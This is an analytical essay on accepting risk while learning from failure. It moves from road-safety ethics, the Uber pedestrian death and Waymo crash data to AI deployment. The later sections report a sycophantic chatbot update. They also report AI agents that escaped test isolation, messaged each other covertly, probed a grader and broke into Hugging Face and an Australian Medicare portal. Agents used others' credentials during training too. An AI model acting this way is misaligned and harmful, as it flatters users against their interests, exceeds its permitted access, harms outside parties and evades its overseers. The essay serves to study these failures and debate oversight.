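The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to travel in return. Road tests are a similar exchange if the town that accepts them receives safer taxis, but not if a poor district hosts the tests while the taxis serve a richer one.

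This responds more directly than a simple sum to the usual complaint about such tests, that one group takes the risk and another gets the benefit. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide where the system begins and ends. A company could claim that everyone benefits from "technological progress" and so justify almost any risk.

The table applies these views to two tests that both prevent several later deaths. The first is certain to kill one known person. The second exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death.

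| View | One known person dies | A million people each run a tiny risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Acceptable if it prevents more harm than any alternative | The same, apart from effects on fear and trust |
| Kantian | Wrong if her death is a means, and hard to defend otherwise | Easier to defend, since people could agree to the risk |
| Contractualist, ex ante | Her complaint has the full weight of a death | Each complaint has a millionth of that weight |
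| Contractualist, ex post | Her complaint has the full weight of a death | So does the eventual victim's |
| Hansson | No exchange could work to her advantage | Acceptable if the million share fairly in the benefits |

The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. If the million risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Most people find the first test much worse, which favours the ex ante view and Hansson's over a simple count of deaths. But the risks add up if companies repeat such tests, and a regulator who approves each test separately could miss this. After a thousand tests on the same million people, each person has run a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and about a thousand have died.

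### Where official figures for tolerable risk come from

Many governments put a money value on preventing a death, which economists estimate by comparing the pay for dangerous and safe jobs. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,320 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $13.2 million for one expected death. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. By that figure, a road barrier that prevents one expected death is worth building at $5 million but not at $50 million.

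The $13.2 million figure is based on the price of small risks before anyone knows who will die, so it doesn't imply that anyone would sell their life for that amount. The ex ante view similarly discounts complaints according to the probability of harm. But the workers choose their jobs and are paid for the risk, while a pedestrian near a test car neither chooses the risk nor is paid for it.

British law puts more of the burden on whoever creates the risk. In a 1949 case about a miner killed in an unsupported roadway, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost, trouble and time would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers now call this making a risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, added rough limits. It treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable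 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. It regarded a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The regulator set these limits by judgement, partly by comparing them with risks that people already live with. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 deaths a year if everyone in a city of a million faced it. Meeting the limit doesn't by itself make those deaths acceptable, because the company must still take every further precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

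### A forecast in favour of early release

Driverless cars are the clearest case for accepting some casualties, because human driving kills so many people. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that he asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

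In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modeled road deaths under three policies, which release driverless cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios of how the cars arrive, spread and improve. Releasing the cars at 10% saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions explored over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

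A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how releasing driverless cars early can save more lives than waiting for safer ones. Suppose human drivers would kill 35,000 people a year and driverless cars take over 10% of the driving. If the cars released now are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 350 lives a year. If they become 50% safer after five years on the road, they then save 1,750 a year, for a total of 10,500 over the first decade. Developers who wait ten years to release a car that is 75% safer save nobody during that decade and 2,625 people a year afterwards. If the early cars stayed 50% safer, the later cars would need another 12 years to match their total lives saved. If the early cars had also become 75% safer by the end of the decade, the later cars would never catch up.

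Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve through use, which increases the benefit of early release. In the example, though, early release saves 3,500 lives over the decade even if the cars never improve. The assumption becomes essential when a car is at first more dangerous than human drivers, because only later improvement can then make up for the early deaths. All the policies in the RAND study start with a car that is already safer than human drivers, so the study does not directly support releasing a more dangerous one.

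The result is also a forecast, and the agreement between scenarios doesn't make it more certain if they all leave out the same thing, such as a public backlash after early crashes. A company can't easily know that its car is 10% safer. At 12 deaths per billion miles, a fleet would have to drive about 50 billion miles for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. Injury crashes are much more common, so about 160 million miles would be enough to detect the same reduction in those.

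### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing cars in Tempe to collect data for improving the system, so she was a casualty of the company's trial-and-error learning. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

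The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Within the braking limits Uber had set, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet. But the system kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers.

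The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The car also would not brake hard just to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

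Several safeguards were missing. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators.

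The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

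Smaller accidents had given little warning. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake even if a collision is unavoidable. It also put a second operator back in the car and made Volvo's emergency braking available. These changes made the tests safer, but Uber could have known without a death that people sometimes cross roads away from crosswalks. The death also slowed the learning that was supposed to justify the risk, because Uber stopped its road tests for nine months.

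A rough calculation suggests that official methods would have favoured keeping the second operator. Uber's fleet had driven the 11-mile test route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Average human drivers would cause about 0.007 deaths over that distance. Uber's cars may therefore have been many times more dangerous than ordinary ones, although one death is far too few to establish a rate and Uber drove many more miles elsewhere. Suppose a second operator costs $1.50 per mile and halves the risk of death. At $13.2 million per life, the operator is worth only 8 cents per mile in a car as safe as an average driver, but is worth the full $1.50 if the car is about 19 times as dangerous. The stricter British rule would require a second operator at a much lower level of danger.

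### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a far better record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
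|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benefits also reach people outside the cars. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. These are the company's own calculations, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat them. Waymo raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and this adjustment is open to question. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

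Outside researchers also found a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with police records of human crashes, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),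 which also calls for better federal monitoring, the IIHS president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

Raw crash counts can be misleading because they tend to rise as a fleet drives more miles. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Robotaxis might also add traffic, but at Waymo's present injury rate, total injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

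The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the national average, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. A few unusual events could change the count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways and covers five areas that get little snow.

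A car that is safer on average can still endanger people in new ways. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction zones. A road worker hit by such a car might well have been safe beside an ordinary taxi. Saving people elsewhere doesn't make up for the harm to that worker, so compensation matters even when the cars prevent more casualties than they cause.

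Waymo's results also don't show that other driverless cars are safe. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues from federal reports that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis and of its supervised driving software rose faster than the miles they drove. Part of the increase for the supervised software may reflect a shift to city streets, which are harder to drive on than motorways. Regulators need comparable data from every company to resolve such disputes.

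The RAND model assumes that the cars improve through use, but it is harder to tell how much Waymo's cars have done so. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind. By 271 million miles, the figures were 95% and 82%. The rise from 92% to 95% depends on a handful of crashes, and the 82% figure did not change. Both figures are averages over all miles to date, which can hide recent progress, and Waymo doesn't publish separate results for each software release.

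### Which premises the record supports

The record strongly supports the premise that if nobody explores, people keep being harmed by a worse solution. Human drivers still injure people several times as often per mile as Waymo's cars do in the same areas. Engineers could not have confirmed this difference without letting the cars drive on real roads.

It also supports the claim that exploration can prevent more harm than it causes, at least for injuries and for one company in the places where it operates. There is still little evidence on deaths. Waymo's totals don't include the harm done by other companies, such as Uber, that tested cars and then left the field, so a full account of the harm from developing driverless cars would have to include Herzberg's death.

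Crash statistics cannot prove that it is right to add up harms, but the trade here is mostly between similar injuries, so even people who refuse to weigh a death against many small conveniences can accept the comparison. Whether companies may impose the risk depends more on how they run their tests. A car that lowers the risk to pedestrians as well as passengers fits Hansson's idea of a fair exchange. Uber's test fits it badly, because Herzberg faced extra danger she had not accepted, and Arizona had no safety review in which someone could have represented her interests.

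The premise that no less harmful way existed is false for Uber. A second operator, closer supervision and better use of simulation would have let the company learn most of what it wanted at much lower risk. We don't know whether the premise holds for Waymo, because nobody has compared its development with a slower or more closely supervised version. Waymo's low crash rate justifies replacing human drivers with its cars, but doesn't show that every injury during development was necessary.

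## Releasing AI systems in order to learn from their failures

A crash is easy to recognise, and Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Companies that release chatbots and AI agents have no comparable benchmark. People use these systems for purposes the designers never planned, so nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong. The designers release a system, watch what happens and change it. Long before these systems existed, people were arguing about whether this is a sensible way to make technology safe.

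### Trials without error

In the 1980s some critics of industry wanted to keep new technologies off the market until their makers had solved the problems they might cause. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this demand *trial without error* and thought nobody could meet it, because people learn most of what a technology does by using it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argues that *resilience*, or learning from errors how to recover in better shape, usually works better than trying to prevent every error. Small trials expose people to small dangers, and what they learn helps them avoid larger ones.

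Caution can also increase danger. The website Contemporary Thinkers summarises one of Wildavsky's examples, in which regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Manufacturers then switch to a much less well-understood substitute, which may be worse. Rules that require everyone to follow the "safest" known practice have a similar effect. A hospital that had to use treatment B because it was the safest on record would never discover that treatment A saves more patients.

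The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that safety has to be searched for, that the search can't be separated from progress in AI, and that open-source AI should therefore be central to any safety strategy. The last step is the weakest, because a developer can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it may learn from an error without being able to correct it.

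### When there is no second trial

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm instead of waiting to learn from it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) concentrates on the most extreme cases, which could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The usual approach is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. Bostrom calls this "unworkable" for existential risks because nobody would be left in a position to learn.

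Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know. He adds that human attitudes to danger developed through trial and error with earthquakes, epidemics and wars, which may leave people badly prepared for a disaster that has never happened before.

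Wildavsky could answer that foresight is unreliable too. Bostrom's own list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen", which is hard to guard against. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people can learn anything about the final failure from small ones. Suppose developers expect to learn from 100 serious failures, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one from which nobody recovers. The chance of at least one such failure is about 10%. If each lesson makes later failures 5% less likely to be unrecoverable, the total chance falls to about 2%. If developers learn only how to repair minor faults, it stays at about 10%.

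### Planned experiments

In *Explorative Experiments*, the Italian philosopher Viola Schiaffonati (2022) looks for an alternative to both open trial and error and a ban on every technology with uncertain effects. The paper discusses robots that search damaged buildings for victims. Their designers can't predict how they will behave in a building that nobody has mapped, and simulators only partly solve this problem. Open trial and error is a poor fit for fragile machines because a flying robot can't survive many collisions. But a ban would also keep useful robots out of disaster areas.

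Schiaffonati proposes introducing such robots gradually, as experiments whose purpose is to find out what they can and can't do. She uses an existing framework of sixteen ethical conditions, several of which concern avoiding harm:

- Before using a robot in the field, designers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about its risks, such as laboratory tests.
- They should monitor it continuously, and be both able and willing to stop it. A rescue robot might have a large red button.
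- They should contain the risk as far as they reasonably can, for example by covering the robot in soft material.
- They should expand the trial deliberately, starting with small buildings that have no victims inside.

Robots will still make mistakes under these conditions, but someone who is looking for mistakes should notice each one before the robot enters a larger building. One difficulty is that the people who design a robot usually also test it. Schiaffonati considers this hard to avoid because the machines are so complex, whereas experimenters in the natural sciences at least try to stay independent of what they study. A company that has spent heavily on a system also has a reason to interpret bad results favorably.

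### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, releases AI systems in stages and corrects them according to what goes wrong in use, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), the company argued that gradual releases create a tight feedback loop and give people and governments time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI had once expected a single leap to very powerful AI, in which case the best preparation would have been to treat weaker systems with great caution. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

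If a company kept its AI systems in the laboratory until they were very powerful, the public would first face their mistakes when those mistakes were most dangerous. This is a good argument for early release, but it holds only if the early failures are small enough for people to recover from. Somebody must also notice the failures and report them to everyone who needs to act, including people outside the company, and the developer must be able to correct the system before it does much more harm. And the small failures must be similar enough to large ones for people to learn something about the large ones.

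In the 2023 document, OpenAI acknowledged that the dangers of release might one day outweigh the benefits, and promised to change its plans significantly if that happened. Three later incidents help show how well the conditions hold in practice.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

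OpenAI was exploring when it compared versions of the model on a sample of users, and the wider release gave it more information. The released model was not exploring, since it did not choose its answers in order to learn from them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and nobody knows how many of them the flattery hurt. No count would include a person who stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot praised the decision. Users had accepted the terms of service, but OpenAI had not asked them whether they wanted to test a new personality for the chatbot.

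OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It promised to test for flattery, to treat it as a reason to block a release, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteering would provide a form of consent that had been missing.

People noticed the failure because the flattery was so crude that users posted examples of it online. Subtler flattery might have pleased users, and their ratings would then have made it look like an improvement. OpenAI could correct the failure because it still had the previous version, although restoring it couldn't undo decisions that users had already made. More powerful systems could have the same problem, since any system that learns from people's approval may learn to please them in ways that harm them.

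### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But many found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

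Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The trouble usually began when agents were given an exercise with no solution. They worked out how to produce the expected answer anyway, but believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI had included no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

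According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents were exploring in the strict sense, because when familiar actions failed, they tried unfamiliar ones to see what would happen. OpenAI was also exploring, since it ran the test to discover what the models could do. It had not released the main model involved and never intended to, but keeping a system in the laboratory doesn't protect the public if the system can get out.

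Neither Hugging Face nor its customers had agreed to any of this. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's August technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and took over an application belonging to a customer of another company. When OpenAI stated that the incident did not affect customer data, it meant the data of its own customers.

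Staff at OpenAI saw the failure well before the break-in, but the people who could have stopped it did not understand what others had seen. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found a serious compromise of an internal system, repaired it, and allowed testing to resume two days later. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who say the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

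OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The test was a poor experiment by Schiaffonati's conditions, because it lacked continuous monitoring and the staff who could have stopped it in June saw no reason to.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding the rewards for agents that recognise an impossible task and stop. This addresses a likely cause, since the TAP study found that rewarding only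 success in training can remove an agent's caution.

It is less certain how much people can learn from this incident about larger ones. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident may therefore make those products seem more dangerous than they are, but it is good evidence of what happens when somebody runs a capable model without such protection. METR had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous records, and it did not examine earlier incidents in training or judge OpenAI's remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that reinforced it and to check whether the planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

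### The breach that Australia heard about in September

OpenAI searched its old records and found another break-in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

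The agent explored much like those in July, looking for another route when the first one failed. This case is more worrying in one respect, because the agent's task was harmless and nobody had asked it to practise hacking. The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. Neither the agency that ran the portal nor the patients behind its statistics had agreed to take part.

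OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email a day later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports Albanese's complaint about the delay. The government has since set up a taskforce and completed a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

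Other failures also became public late or through someone else. In September OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with a set of six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it added four more, two of which it rated "critical" but took months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The public learned from the news agency Reuters that agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Prompt reporting is the condition for learning from failure that OpenAI's record supports least. The delay matters because the owner of a damaged system can't repair a weakness it hasn't heard of, and other developers can't check their own agents for the same behaviour.

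### Did agents cause damage during training?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. Training is more dangerous than testing in one way, because learning can reinforce a harmful action that happens to succeed. There is evidence that agents reached external systems during training, but little evidence so far that they damaged those systems.

OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 13 May 2026 in which an agent needed a missing file. It searched Hugging Face with someone else's access credential, which was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents in a research workload used six such credentials to create material on the platform. OpenAI describes no damage from either event, though both times the agents used other people's accounts without permission. A review that covered both training and test runs revealed the Medicare breach.

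OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent one another unauthorised messages. Training had reinforced some of the probing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July may therefore have learned part of their behaviour weeks earlier, in trials that hurt nobody. Counting outside damage during training would not have revealed this.

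### Who should pay

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, presenting it as a discovery that everyone can learn from before something worse happens. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. If he is right, OpenAI could have learned the same lesson without the harm to Hugging Face.

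There is evidence for both views. The agents used previously unknown weaknesses in software, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind. But its staff had seen agents break the same rules in May and June, and OpenAI concedes that some of those signs should have led to an earlier response.

California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a community shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. At least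 eight states were already suing the company over harm from ChatGPT. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, for example, alleges that it put releasing products quickly ahead of users' safety.

California also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 public. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the order to give up profits would probably matter more than the penalties. Civil penalties go to the government, not the victims, so Hugging Face would have to seek compensation separately. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach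 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, though its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The case for making developers pay is that they choose the risk, can reduce it at the lowest cost and profit from what they learn. None of this was true of Hugging Face. The main objection is that payment may discourage disclosure. A company that searches billions of old records and publishes what it finds gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while a competitor that never searches produces no such evidence. METR raised a similar concern when it wrote that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about incidents. Legislators could weaken the incentive to stay silent by making developers liable for harm whether or not they disclose it, and by penalizing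 late reporting. But this would work only if outsiders had some chance of finding undisclosed incidents.

### Slowing the search

Developers can learn from a failure only if they understand it before they build something more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addresses this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require the leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit independent evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

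The incidents give some idea of how much time developers have needed.

| Incident | Harm began | OpenAI recognised it | OpenAI told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Within 3 days | Within days |
| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) |

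A wait of 60 days would have been just long enough for OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach, but not for Australia to hear of it. OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face break-in 46 days after it happened, but 106 days after agents left the first unauthorised message in training. A wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore about right for a fault that appears early, but too short for one that stays hidden in the records for weeks.

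Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. This is a reason to limit the rules to the most capable models, but a wait could still make those models safer.

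The objection from competition is harder to answer. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable of such attacks as its own. If careful companies wait and others don't, the careful ones may lose their lead without making anyone safer. Defenders also need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so delay can leave software unrepaired for longer, an argument similar to Wildavsky's. Competition is a stronger objection to a wait that binds only a few companies than to one that binds all of them.

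A waiting period also achieves little unless somebody uses it to investigate. The economic case for delaying irreversible acts likewise assumes that people will learn something during the delay. Companies would have to search their records during those weeks and let outsiders see the results. Even then, the rule might not have prevented the July attack, which took place during the kind of testing that a waiting period is supposed to allow. If the first serious failure were the kind Bostrom describes, people would learn from it too late.

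A rule could make companies wait until they have evidence that they have fixed the problem, rather than for a set number of days. OpenAI is doing something like this with its largest training run, which it has put on hold while it tests smaller models and checks its safeguards. But OpenAI, which bears the cost of every extra week, decides when the evidence is good enough. Under Amodei's plan, a government could block the run if it disagreed.
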